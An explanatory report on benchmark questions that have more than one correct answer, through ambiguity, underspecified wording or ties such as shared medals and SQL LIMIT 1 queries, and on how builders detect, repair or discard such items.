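# Ambiguous and tied answers in question-answering benchmarks: rewriting or discarding the question

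## When does a benchmark question have no single right answer?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well a language model answers. Each question has a stored answer, and a program or a second model compares the response with it. The model's score is the share of its responses that are correct, and researchers use these scores to rank models and track progress.

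Some benchmark questions have more than one right answer. Two athletes may have shared the medal in question, the question may omit the year, or a name in it may belong to two people. If the benchmark accepts only one answer, a model can respond correctly and still lose the point. Benchmark builders who find such a question can rewrite it, discard it, or keep it and change which responses earn credit.

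### Items, keys and scoring

An *item* is one benchmark question together with its stored answer (the *gold answer*, or *key*) and its scoring rule. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual rules for short factual answers. Under exact match, a response is correct only if it matches a listed gold answer, apart from differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit for the words that a response shares with the closest gold answer. Many newer benchmarks use a language model to judge whether the response and key mean the same thing.

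Whatever the scoring rule, the results are usually recorded in a grid with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. A model's score is the sum of its row (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*). The grid has no separate entry for a correct answer that differs from the one in the answer key.

Listing several gold answers for a question helps a little. NQ-open, a benchmark of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, accepts a match with any string on a question's list. But the lists are short. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) counted 1.2 distinct gold answers per question in NQ-open's development set and 1.8 in its test set, and some of those are only variants of one name.

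### Readings and answers

A question *q*, with no context beyond its own words, has a set of *readings*, the interpretations that a reasonable person could give it. Each reading *r* has a set of correct answers, *A*(*r*). *W*(*q*) is the set of all answers that are correct under at least one reading. The question is sound only if *W*(*q*) contains exactly one answer, counting different spellings of an answer once.

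In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition. They call a question ambiguous when it has more than one correct answer. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

Counting the pool shows that an item is defective, but explaining why requires looking at the question's possible readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions that are useful here, although it uses them to estimate a model's uncertainty: each reading has a single answer, and different readings have different answers. If a reading has several answers, the question has a *tie*. If every reading has one answer but different readings have different answers, the problem is the wording. Either the question omits a condition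 (an *underspecified question*) or a word or name in it has more than one meaning (*semantic ambiguity*).

A question with several readings can still be scored fairly if every reading leads to the same answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the tallest building in the world, which one person may measure to the tip and another to the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, the question has one right answer, though a new building with a taller spire could change that.

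A clearly worded question can have more than one right answer when there is a tie. In the men's high jump at the Tokyo Olympics, Mutaz Barshim of Qatar and Gianmarco Tamberi of Italy had no misses up to 2.37 metres, and both then failed three times at 2.39. They decided against a jump-off and shared the gold medal (World Athletics, *Barshim and Tamberi share high jump success in Tokyo*, 2021). "Who won the men's high jump at the Tokyo Olympics?" therefore has one reading but two correct answers, and adding the date or venue would not reduce them to one. Changing the question to "Who jumped highest in that final?" would give it three correct answers, because Maksim Nedasekau of Belarus, who took bronze, also cleared 2.37, with an earlier miss at 2.35.

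The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory on which a question has a single true exhaustive answer, which names everybody who fits and rules out everybody else. For the high jump question, that would be "Barshim and Tamberi, and no one else". On this view the question is fine, and a key that holds only one of the names is wrong. But the same entry notes that "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes exactly one president, and many people would hear "who won" the same way. A model that has learned to answer such questions with one name will do so here. Whether to blame the question or the key is partly a choice. The same choice arises with database questions, where a request for the top row may match several rows.

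A question may have no single right answer because it is underspecified. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that ask about pictures, quotes the question "How big can this plant become?" Height and spread give different numbers, and the question doesn't specify which is wanted. Another example is a question about when an animal's mating period is, which could be answered with a season, a month or an age.

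"What is the capital of Georgia?" is semantically ambiguous because "Georgia" names both a country, whose capital is Tbilisi, and an American state, whose capital is Atlanta. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. The ambiguity comes from the name itself, not from a condition left out by accident.

Philosophers of language distinguish these last two defects quite firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bat", which has two meanings, with "uncle", which has one meaning but leaves open whether he is the mother's or the father's brother. The two defects are often harder to separate in benchmark questions. The Jungle Book question can be read as using a title that two works share or as missing a year, and adding the year fixes it either way.

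Terminology varies between papers. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" broadly, including for a question about "the Giants" that could mean the football team or the baseball team. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, reserves the word for requests that nobody can complete without the missing information. This difference alone makes prevalence figures from different papers hard to compare.

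### Defects and difficulties of other kinds

A model can lose a point on an item for reasons that have nothing to do with readings or ties.

The simplest case is a *wrong key*. In NQ-open, the key to a question about who was first into the National Inventors Hall of Fame is John Fitch. Min and colleagues found that Thomas Edison entered in 1973 and Fitch only in 2006. Fitch is the earliest-born inventor in the hall, which may explain the error. The question has one reading and one correct answer, so correcting the key is enough.

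A question may also have one answer that can be written in several ways. For the artwork on Pink Floyd's *The Wall*, "Gerald Scarfe" and "Gerald Anthony Scarfe" refer to the same man. The problem is worse in mathematics and physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a question about the tension in a rope, where *P* is the weight of a ball. The key was √6*P*/18 and the model answered *P*/(3√6). The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key, but the benchmark's scoring program gave the answer zero.

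Differences in wording can outnumber real ambiguities. Kamalloo and colleagues collected 12 systems' answers to 301 NQ-open questions and found 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. Of these, 50.3% said the same thing as the key in other words, while ambiguous questions and wrong keys together accounted for 14%. These proportions will not carry over to a benchmark that uses a good judge model, because the systems date from 2023 or earlier and exact match is a very literal rule. They do show that a mismatch with the key is weak evidence on its own.

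A question can also have one right answer that the sources do not settle. One question in the benchmark FRAMES asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. According to some historical accounts, the father of the composer, Franz Liszt, died of typhoid fever, but others dispute this. The automatic classifier that Huang and colleagues used labeled the question underspecified. Under the definition above it isn't, because the wording is complete and the death had a cause, even if biographers disagree about what it was. Rewording the question won't resolve that disagreement, though a benchmark builder might still want to discard it.

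Finally, whether a question has a single right answer doesn't depend on what a particular model has learned. Some questions are hard but not ambiguous. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that tests when models should ask for clarification, drops questions about the profession or spouse of an obscure person whose name has only one plausible bearer, because such questions test knowledge. Conversely, Tang and colleagues point out that a model that has only learned about the 2016 *Jungle Book* will readily answer "Scarlett Johansson", even though the question is still ambiguous.

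Audits often group several of these faults together. Ansari and colleagues count ambiguity, missing assumptions and incorrect reference solutions as "benchmark errors", and Truong and colleagues list ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading as reasons for calling a question invalid. The reported number of "flawed questions" is therefore usually larger than the number of ambiguous ones, sometimes much larger.

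### Where careful people disagree

The definition leans on two judgements: which readings are reasonable, and when two answers are really one.

Lee and colleagues count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers logically conflict, meaning that two of them cannot both be true under one reading. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" can be answered correctly with a peak, a state or a country. The question is labeled ambiguous in the AmbigQA data, but Lee and colleagues say it is not, because all three answers describe the same place at different levels of detail. Using this test, they judged 206 AmbigQA questions unambiguous that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous.

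Both positions are defensible, but the choice between them considerably affects how many questions count as ambiguous. The audit of picture questions found 59% of the questions in one benchmark, E-VQA, ambiguous, and 47% in another, InfoSeek. Nearly half of the E-VQA total (27.5 of the 59 points) comes from questions that don't specify a place or the level of detail wanted, such as "North America" or "United States". Under Lee and colleagues' test, some of these questions would not count as ambiguous.

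The conflict test treats ties as unambiguous. In the high jump question, "Barshim won gold" and "Tamberi won gold" are both true under the same reading. This seems right as a claim about language, but an item whose key lists only "Barshim" will still penalise a model that answers "Tamberi", and a builder who screens only for conflict will miss the incomplete key.

Deciding which interpretations of a question are reasonable is also hard. Nahum and colleagues ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. Canada and Australia have ten-dollar bills too, but most people who ask probably mean the American one. A strict benchmark builder would add the country to the question, while a more relaxed one would say that recognizing what the asker means is part of the skill being tested, so a model that answers about Australia has made a mistake.

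### AmbigQA and the first large count

Before 2020, benchmarks for open-domain question answering, where the system has to find the answer in a large body of text, generally treated each question as having one clear answer. Min and colleagues calculated that pairs of annotators who had answered the same NQ-open test question agreed only 49.2% of the time, which they attributed largely to ambiguity. In *AmbigQA*, they tried to measure that ambiguity directly.

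The AmbigNQ dataset contains 14,042 questions from NQ-open. Paid crowd workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each answer, so that only that answer was correct. For each development and test question, two workers did this independently and another checked and merged their results. A single worker handled each training question, and nobody checked the result. The dataset has an average of 2.1 distinct answers per question.

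About 49% of the questions in the whole collection are ambiguous. The paper's headline figure of over half holds for the development set (51%) and the test set (56%), but not for the much larger training set (47%). The paper suggests that single workers missed some answers in the training set, so 47% may be too low. The test set is also biased, because NQ-open's builders assembled it in a way that favours questions on which annotators struggle to find an answer.

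The paper also sorts 100 random development questions by type. A question could have more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type | Share | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event references | 39% | The season of *Grey's Anatomy* in which Meredith and Derek marry | Season 5 (informally); season 7 (legally) |
| Properties | 27% | Number of episodes in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* | 25 without the OVA (video-release) episode; 26 with it |
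| Entity references | 23% | Career sacks of the American footballer Clay Matthews | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.); 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| Answer types | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name" | Hillsong Live (the group); Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Time-dependency | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out | A different date for each season |
| Multiple sub-questions | 3% | British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement | Winston Churchill; Victor Hope |

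The entity references are the plainest cases of semantic ambiguity, and the time-dependent questions are clearly underspecified. Much of the rest is harder to spot. Few people would suspect that the *Grey's Anatomy* question has two answers before reading about the show, and Min and colleagues stress that many of the ambiguities surfaced only after workers had looked at Wikipedia.

Huang and colleagues left AmbigNQ out of the main data for testing their classifier because its workers had applied inconsistent thresholds and because searching Wikipedia for every answer counts much finer distinctions as ambiguity than a reader of the question would. Two workers answering the same question independently reached an F1 of 60.8 out of 100 against each other. After checking, the F1 between workers and two AmbigNQ authors was 89.0 on a sample of 50. "About half" is therefore a fair estimate of how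 many NQ-open questions have a second answer that a diligent searcher can defend, but the share that an ordinary reader would find ambiguous is probably smaller.

The rate also varies between benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues ran their classifier over four benchmarks in 2026, it flagged 15.9% of the questions sampled from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES. The classifier matched expert labels only 77% of the time, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rate depends heavily on where the questions come from. Quiz writers try to write questions with only one answer, which people typing into a search box have no reason to do.

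Ties barely appear in any of these counts. None of AmbigQA's six types covers them, and its format makes them hard to include because each answer needs an edited question that makes the other answers wrong. For the high jump, one edited question would have to ask which Italian won, which would partly give away the answer.

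## What happens when several answers tie?

Ties are easiest to study in benchmarks that use databases, because a builder can check the data to see whether two rows share first place. In a *text-to-SQL* benchmark, a model receives a database and a question in English, and it writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. A program runs this query and a reference query that a person wrote beforehand as the answer key. The model's *execution accuracy* is the share of its queries that return the same result as the reference.

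### Two students with the same grade

Suppose a table called `students` has four rows:

| name | grade |
|---|---|
| Ana | 88 |
| Ben | 95 |
| Chloe | 95 |
| Dev | 91 |

The question is "Which student has the highest grade?" A common way to answer it is to sort the students by grade, highest first, and keep the first row:

```sql
SELECT name FROM students ORDER BY grade DESC LIMIT 1;
```

This returns Ben or Chloe, but never both. SQL doesn't define an order among rows with equal sort values, so the result depends on the database software and on details such as the order in which someone entered the rows. Another query finds the highest grade first and then returns everybody who has it:

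```sql
SELECT name FROM students
WHERE grade = (SELECT MAX(grade) FROM students);
```

This returns both Ben and Chloe.

If the reference is the first query and it happens to return Ben, a model whose query returns Chloe or both names loses the point, even though all three results are defensible. Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* that the usual metric on BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, ignores row order and repeated rows. The results still don't match under that metric, because {Ben}, {Chloe} and {Ben, Chloe} are different sets.

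Even two queries that both end in `LIMIT 1` can return different answers when there is a tie. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, give a pair that differ only in the order they join two tables. Each query counts the rows in every group and keeps the group with the lowest count, and two groups tie. In SQLite, the database software that BIRD uses, both queries return −1, so a benchmark would accept either as a match for the other. In MySQL, one returns 0 and the other −1. When An and Rigger entered the rows of one table in the opposite order, both MySQL results became −1. Whether a model's answer is marked correct can therefore depend on the join order, the database software and the order of the rows, even though none of these is relevant to the question.

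### Other queries that leave the answer open

Pourreza and Rafiei looked for ties in three benchmarks in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023). Spider covers 200 databases, with queries written by computer science students. Spider-DK adds questions that need some domain knowledge to Spider. BIRD has 12,751 queries over 95 databases. A tie for first place is the most common kind in all three benchmarks, and Pourreza and Rafiei also describe three other kinds of tie.

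A query may keep the first *n* rows (`LIMIT n`) rather than only the first. If it has no sort order, any *n* matching rows are a valid result. *Logos* (2026), a paper on checking rewritten SQL queries, gives an example in which 21 users meet the conditions and the query keeps 20, so there are 21 valid results, one for each user who could be left out. If the query does sort the rows, the result is ambiguous when rows tie at the cutoff. For example, if Ana had also scored 91, she and Dev would tie for the last place in a list of the top three students.

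The `GROUP BY` clause gathers rows into groups and returns one row per group. Some reference queries group a table by country and also return a language, without specifying which of the country's languages. Oracle and DB2 reject such a query. SQLite runs it and returns an arbitrary language for each country.

The last kind combines `DISTINCT`, which removes repeated rows, with a sort on a column that the query doesn't return. One Spider query lists distinct district names in order of city area. If two cities of different sizes share a district name, the name could appear at either city's position in the list. Only the order is ambiguous, so this would not affect a comparison that ignores order, like BIRD's.

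The `GROUP BY` cases don't fit the definition of a tie well. A question that asks for the languages spoken in each country has one right answer, the full list, so a reference that returns one language per country is wrong. This affects how to read the counts below, although these cases are a minority.

### How many queries could tie, and how many do

Pourreza and Rafiei counted the queries in each development set, the public part of a benchmark that researchers use for testing:

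| Benchmark | `LIMIT 1` | `LIMIT n` | `GROUP BY` | `ORDER BY` with `DISTINCT` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 255 | 42 | 20 | 4 | 321 (20.9%) |
| Spider | 171 | 10 | 51 | 2 | 234 (22.6%) |
| Spider-DK | 94 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 128 (23.9%) |

These are counts of queries whose answers *could* tie. A `LIMIT` clause is visible in the text of a query. Pourreza and Rafiei found the `GROUP BY` and `ORDER BY` cases by moving the databases to PostgreSQL, which is stricter than SQLite, and noting which queries failed. Neither method shows whether the data contain a tie. If Chloe's grade were 94, for example, both queries about the students would return Ben.

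They then tested how much ties matter in practice. They rewrote the `LIMIT 1` references to return all tied rows, using the highest or lowest value as in the second student query. They also repaired the `GROUP BY` references by adding the missing columns to the grouping. They did not change `LIMIT n` queries with *n* above 1, because breaking those ties was not straightforward. They then scored the revised references against the originals, treating the revised ones as a model's output.

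| Benchmark | References rewritten | Execution accuracy against the originals | Rewritten references that failed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 206 | 92.3% | 80 (39%) |
| Spider-DK | 112 | 95% | 27 (24%) |
| BIRD | 252 | 96.9% | 48 (19%) |

The accuracy figures cover the whole development set, including unchanged queries. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that an unchanged query always matches itself. It shows that most of the rewritten queries still returned the original result. Pourreza and Rafiei suspect that the test data contain few ties. As evidence, they cite two Spider queries for the stadium with the highest average, which Spider's scoring program accepts as equal although one uses `LIMIT 1` and the other uses the maximum.

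A second metric, *exact set match*, compares the clauses of two queries without running them. On Spider, the revised references scored 81.6%, and they would have scored about 80% if all 206 rewritten queries had failed to match. So nearly all of the rewritten queries have different clauses from the originals, but only about two in five return different results on the test data.

Ties for first place may be only part of the reason for Spider's lower execution accuracy. Spider also has more of the faulty `GROUP BY` queries than BIRD does, and its scoring program runs each query on several databases that its builders chose to expose differences, which gives a tie more chances to appear. The test doesn't separate these causes.

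In other benchmarks, ties affect nearly every query that sorts its results and keeps only the top rows. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026) audits DBLP-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about a computer science bibliography with reference queries in SPARQL, a query language for graph data. Of the 1,000 reference queries in the test set, 998 use `LIMIT`, almost always to keep ten rows. Of those 998, 723 have no sort order, and 255 of the 275 that do have a tie at the cutoff.

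After Fitch repaired the benchmark, the F1 score of Fitch's own system rose from 17.5 to 79.0. Fitch attributes most of the rise to references that now have a fixed result, but the repair also included rewritten questions and corrected references, and Fitch did not test the steps separately. A comparison on the unrepaired version shows the effect of ties more clearly. Giving the model a clearer vocabulary for the database raised the share of responses that contained the reference's rows from 43.0% to 52.9%, yet F1 fell from 23.0 to 17.5 because a response that returned every correct row lost credit for each row outside the reference's arbitrary ten.

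### The score a perfect model can expect

A short calculation gives the cost of ties when each item has only one key. Suppose a share *r* of the items have *k* tied answers each, and the key holds one of them. A perfect model gets every other item right, which contributes 1 − *r* to its score. On a tied item it picks one of the *k* correct answers at random and matches the key with probability 1/*k*, so these items contribute *r*/*k*. The expected score is

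(1 − *r*) + *r*/*k* = 1 − *r*(1 − 1/*k*).

If 20% of items have tied answers (*r* = 0.2) and each of those has two (*k* = 2), a model that never makes a mistake scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, or 90%, on average. With three tied answers per tied item it scores about 87%, and as *k* grows the score approaches 80%.

A perfect model's actual score varies slightly around this average by chance. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 200 two-way ties, the number of tied items it gets right has a standard deviation of about 7, or 0.7 percentage points of its score, so two perfect models could easily score a percentage point apart.

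*r* must be the share of items whose data actually tie, so using the 20.9% of BIRD queries that could tie would greatly overstate the loss. If the failures in the rewriting test are a rough guide, *r* is about 0.03 for BIRD and 0.08 for Spider. With two-way ties, a perfect model would then score about 98% on BIRD and 96% on Spider on average.

Real models don't choose at random, however. If a model matches the key on tied items with probability *p*, its expected score is 1 − *r*(1 − *p*). A model that returns every tied row has *p* = 0 and loses all of these items. One that writes the same `LIMIT 1` query as the reference, for the same software, has *p* close to 1 and loses almost none. Pourreza and Rafiei call the accuracies from their rewriting test a loose upper bound on what models can achieve. For ties, that holds only for models that return all tied rows, and a model that writes queries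 the way the references do can score higher.

There is some evidence that models learn to mishandle ties from their training data. Pourreza and Rafiei judged by hand the queries for 102 Spider questions that two systems had both failed, without knowing which queries came from which system and which were references. They accepted 81.6% of the queries from DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, 25.5% of those from T5+PICARD, a smaller model trained on Spider, and 67.3% of the references. T5+PICARD mishandled ties under `LIMIT` exactly as often as the references did, while DIN-SQL did so less often. About 18% of Spider's training queries can tie, so their training set gives models many examples that return one arbitrary row.

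The sample is small, and Pourreza and Rafiei had built DIN-SQL themselves. The overall acceptance rates also reflect wrong columns and wrong conditions, which were more common than mishandled ties. Still, the results suggest that an item with an unacknowledged tie can favour a model that repeats the reference's mistake over one that answers more completely.

### Detecting ties automatically

When the answer key is a query, a program can check the current data for ties. For the student question, it counts the students whose grade equals the maximum. For a `LIMIT n` query, it compares the sort values of row *n* and the next row. The program should count distinct answers, not rows, because a tie is harmless if the tied rows give the same answer. For example, the answer to "What is the highest grade?" is 95 whether the query finds Ben's row or Chloe's.

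A count like this misses a tie that would appear only if the data changed. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, instead use what they call formal verification. Their tool, SpotIt, searches for a small database on which the model's query and the reference query return different results. It translates both queries into logical constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints. The search starts with at most one row per table and goes up to five. SpotIt then runs both queries on any database the solver finds, to confirm that the results differ.

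Klopfenstein and colleagues give an example of a tie from BIRD. The question asks for the highest-scoring comment on posts with 100 to 150 views. The reference query and the model's query find the comments in different ways, but both sort by score and keep one row, and they return the same result on BIRD's own database. SpotIt found a database with two posts and one comment on each, both with a score of 1, on which the two queries return different but equally good answers. The researchers label the item ambiguous because neither the question nor its accompanying hint gives a rule for breaking ties.

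Klopfenstein and colleagues also used SpotIt to score ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD more strictly. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top system dropped to third. Ties can explain only a small part of this. In a sample of 50 disagreements involving that system, the question was ambiguous in 10%, including ambiguities other than ties. The model's query was wrong in 26%, and the reference query was wrong in more than half. SpotIt is probably more useful for auditing items than for ranking models, because a model can lose a point over a tie that doesn't occur in BIRD's data.

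Formal tools also raise false alarms about ties, because the solver's model of sorting doesn't always match the database's behavior. In one BIRD case, two posts had missing view counts. The solver predicted that two queries for the most viewed post would return different owners, but in SQLite they returned the same one. An and Rigger tested VeriEQL, the checker that SpotIt extends, and traced 54% of its false alarms to queries that don't fully determine the sort order.

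An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, avoids false alarms by running both queries on many generated databases, but it misses most ties. Among 1,111 pairs of queries from Spider and BIRD that at least one tool had shown to differ, 16 differed only because the database software made an arbitrary choice, and in 15 of those the choice was among rows with equal sort values. SQLWitness caught 31% of the 16, and VeriEQL caught 75%. Many of these differences appear only when rows are inserted in a particular order, which random generation may never produce. For a builder who only wants to know whether an item currently has a tie, counting the rows tied at the cutoff is simpler and more reliable than either tool.

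### Remedies for a tied item

The builder has five options:

| Remedy | In the student example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all tied answers | "List every student who has the highest grade" | Rewrite most `LIMIT 1` references; the question needs new wording |
| State a tie-breaking rule | "If students tie, give the first name alphabetically" | Add a column to the sort; the question needs the matching rule |
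| Change the data | Raise Ben's grade to 96 | Edit the value and count again |
| Accept any tied answer | Ben or Chloe earns the point | List the tied rows and compare |
| Discard | Remove the item | Remove every item that the count flags |

Asking for all tied answers keeps the item and makes its answer definite. The builder has to change the question as well as the reference, since changing only the reference would instead penalize models that return a single name. The full list of answers can also be too long. Fitch removed the limit from 954 DBLP-QuAD references and added conditions such as a year or venue to 305 queries to keep the complete answers manageable.

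A tie-breaking rule works only if it leaves no ties. Alphabetical order fails if both students are called Chloe, and the rule then needs something unique, such as a student number. Adding a tie-breaking rule also makes the question less natural, because few people who want to know the top student care who comes first in the alphabet.

Benchmark builders can quickly break a tie by changing the data if the database is invented. They can't do this for questions about the real world, such as who won a high jump in which two athletes received gold medals. Editing a shared database may also change the answers to other questions. Once the tie is gone, the question can no longer be used to test whether a model handles ties well.

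A benchmark can keep the question unchanged and accept any tied answer. Royer and colleagues automated this in a scoring program called DF-Match. For the question "Which client spent the most?", the reference query sorts clients by total spending and keeps the first. DF-Match derives a second query from it that lists every client with the highest total, and any of those clients earns the point. DF-Match compares only as many rows as the reference query returned, so if two clients tie, a response that lists both also passes. A ranked list of all the clients would pass for the same reason, which seems too generous.

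Royer and colleagues checked 103 BIRD responses on which DF-Match and BIRD's own metric disagreed, and the human annotator agreed with DF-Match on 99 of them. However, only one person, an author of the paper, annotated each response, and not all the disagreements involved ties. DF-Match's rule for ties at the cutoff also applies less widely than the example suggests. A language model first sorts the questions into classes, and the rule applies only to a class that contains 1.5% of BIRD's questions, whereas about 19% of BIRD's development queries use `LIMIT`, by Pourreza and Rafiei's count. Accepting several answers is sound for ties, because every accepted answer is correct under the same reading of the question, but it is harder to justify when the answers depend on different readings.

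Discarding questions is the easiest remedy to automate, but also the easiest to overdo. A filter that removes every query that could tie would cut about a fifth of each benchmark, including most questions about the highest, youngest or largest item. Removing only the questions whose data do tie would cut far fewer, perhaps 3% of BIRD and 8% of Spider if the rewriting test is a fair guide. But a builder with access to the database has little reason to discard even these, because the query that detects a tie also returns all the correct answers.

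## How do builders find questions with more than one answer?

When a benchmark's answers come from a database, a program can find a tie by counting rows. Most question-answering benchmarks have no such database, so a person or a language model has to notice the second answer. Builders try to prevent these questions while writing a benchmark, and auditors search finished benchmarks for any that remain.

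### Rules for question writers

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the rules they gave its writers. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer, so writers had to specify the kind of answer they wanted. For example, Barack and Michelle Obama met in Chicago at the law firm Sidley & Austin, so a writer could not ask where they met, only in which city or at which company. Writers also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

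Answers also had to stay the same over time. For example, a question about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify a season. Writers could not just add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought that would make the questions contrived.

These rules mainly prevent underspecified questions. They are less effective against tied answers, because a writer who doesn't know that two athletes shared a medal can follow every rule and still write a question with two answers.

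Wei and colleagues also used ChatGPT to flag questions with missing units, changeable answers or multiple answers, and the writers revised those questions. Then a second person answered each question without seeing the writer's answer, and said whether the question had a single indisputable answer that would not change. Wei and colleagues removed the question if the two answers differed or if the second person said no.

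To estimate how many faults remained, they gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third person. The automatic grader marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. They found that 15 of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third person's, which left 28 questions with real faults, or 2.8% of the 1,000.

Only some of those 28 were ambiguous. Wei and colleagues name three common faults. The first is ambiguity, as in a question about the distance between two cities that doesn't specify driving or flying distance. The second is having more than one correct answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so the two years are tied. The third is disagreement between reputable sources, such as over when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

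SimpleQA's writing rules surely helped keep its rate to about 3%, but that figure isn't comparable to the half of NQ-open questions that AmbigQA's workers found ambiguous. Those workers searched for every answer they could defend, while SimpleQA's third person gave only one.

Another SimpleQA rule probably worked against the first. To keep the benchmark hard, writers could use a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. A model that gives a second valid answer looks wrong to a writer who has only one answer in mind, so this rule favours ambiguous questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later selection from the same questions, carries a similar risk. When choosing among questions with the same source, it preferred those that three models had all answered incorrectly.

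### More checkers, and what they cost

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants that can browse the web and read files. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) had two new people answer each question independently, and accepted the question if both agreed with its writer. They found that ambiguities were rarely obvious to the person who wrote the question. For instance, a question about a web page might have different answers in different versions of the page.

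Mialon and colleagues report that 68% of the questions were good as written. They corrected or removed the other 32%, and presumably corrected more than they removed, since they say that most disagreements needed only a simple fix. Some of these questions may not have been ambiguous, because people also make mistakes. Mialon and colleagues estimate that their annotators answered 92% of the questions correctly.

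Writing, checking and repairing each question took about two hours of annotators' time, or more than 900 hours for the whole benchmark. Even so, Mialon and colleagues accept that some ambiguities may remain.

Asking people directly whether a question is ambiguous is cheaper. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with several correct choices, asked five annotators whether each question and its choices were clearly written, and kept those that more than 80% of them approved. At least two people then checked the answers to each of the 1,650 remaining questions, and a third settled disagreements. This second check removed another 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement. The wording check probably missed some of these because a clearly written question can still have two right answers.

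People also disagree about how much a question needs to state. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests models on British public health guidance, had experts estimate how many of its multiple-choice questions were invalid or ambiguous. The experts had to decide whether a question needed to name a place, a period or a group of patients, and when a tempting wrong choice was as good as the intended answer. Both judgements are partly subjective, so pairs of experts reviewed the first 150 questions and the whole group discussed every disagreement. Single reviewers then checked the other 650.

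### The assumptions that people share

Independent answers expose an ambiguity only if people read the question differently. Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, and a share *p* of people choose the more common reading. Two people give the same answer with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If two people answer a question with two equally common readings (*p* = 0.5), they agree half the time, so comparing their answers reveals half of such questions. If nine people in ten choose the same reading (*p* = 0.9), the two agree 82% of the time, and the comparison misses most of these questions.

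A third person also catches few of the lopsided questions. Among those with *p* = 0.9 that have already passed, the third answer differs from the other two only 11% of the time. SimpleQA's final check would therefore have missed most of its lopsided questions, and the true number of ambiguous questions could be several times the number the check found.

This calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that people answer independently, when those who look up an answer often land on the same page. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and if an article mentions only one of two possible answers, everyone who relies on it will miss the other. Wei and colleagues required sources from at least two websites for each question, which helps unless both sites omit the same answer.

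How much this matters depends on how strictly a builder defines ambiguity. Mialon and colleagues accept questions that are ambiguous to "a perfectly logical computer" but clear to people, as the ten-dollar bill question is to most. That view is harder to defend when a question seems clear only because no one knows a second answer exists.

### Comparing the gold answer with a rival

After the questions are written, a builder can use a model's own responses to find possible second answers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter of this kind. Reflection AI used it on web-search questions for training its Beam model by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each correct answer. The same steps would work on a benchmark:

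1. A model answers the question several times.
2. The builders extract any answer that differs from the gold answer and occurs more than once.
3. A model compares this alternative with the gold answer and judges which of them satisfies the question.

The comparison has four possible results:

| Judgement | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Only the gold answer satisfies the question | No fault found |
| Both answers satisfy it | Underspecified |
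| Neither answer satisfies it | Contradictory |
| The alternative is better than the gold answer | Gold answer probably wrong |

Reflection AI drops the question in the last three cases. It uses "underspecified" more broadly than this report does, to include ties such as the shared high jump medal.

The main advantage of this filter is that it separates questions with wrong answer keys from questions with several answers, which a count of failed responses can't do. The filter also gives the builder a specific second answer to check, which is much easier than thinking of one.

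The filter finds nothing, however, if the model's answers always rest on the same interpretation of the question as the answer key. It can also miss an answer that the model gives only occasionally. If the model has a 10% chance of giving the second answer on each attempt, that answer has only a 19% chance of appearing at least twice in eight attempts. More attempts or several models would help.

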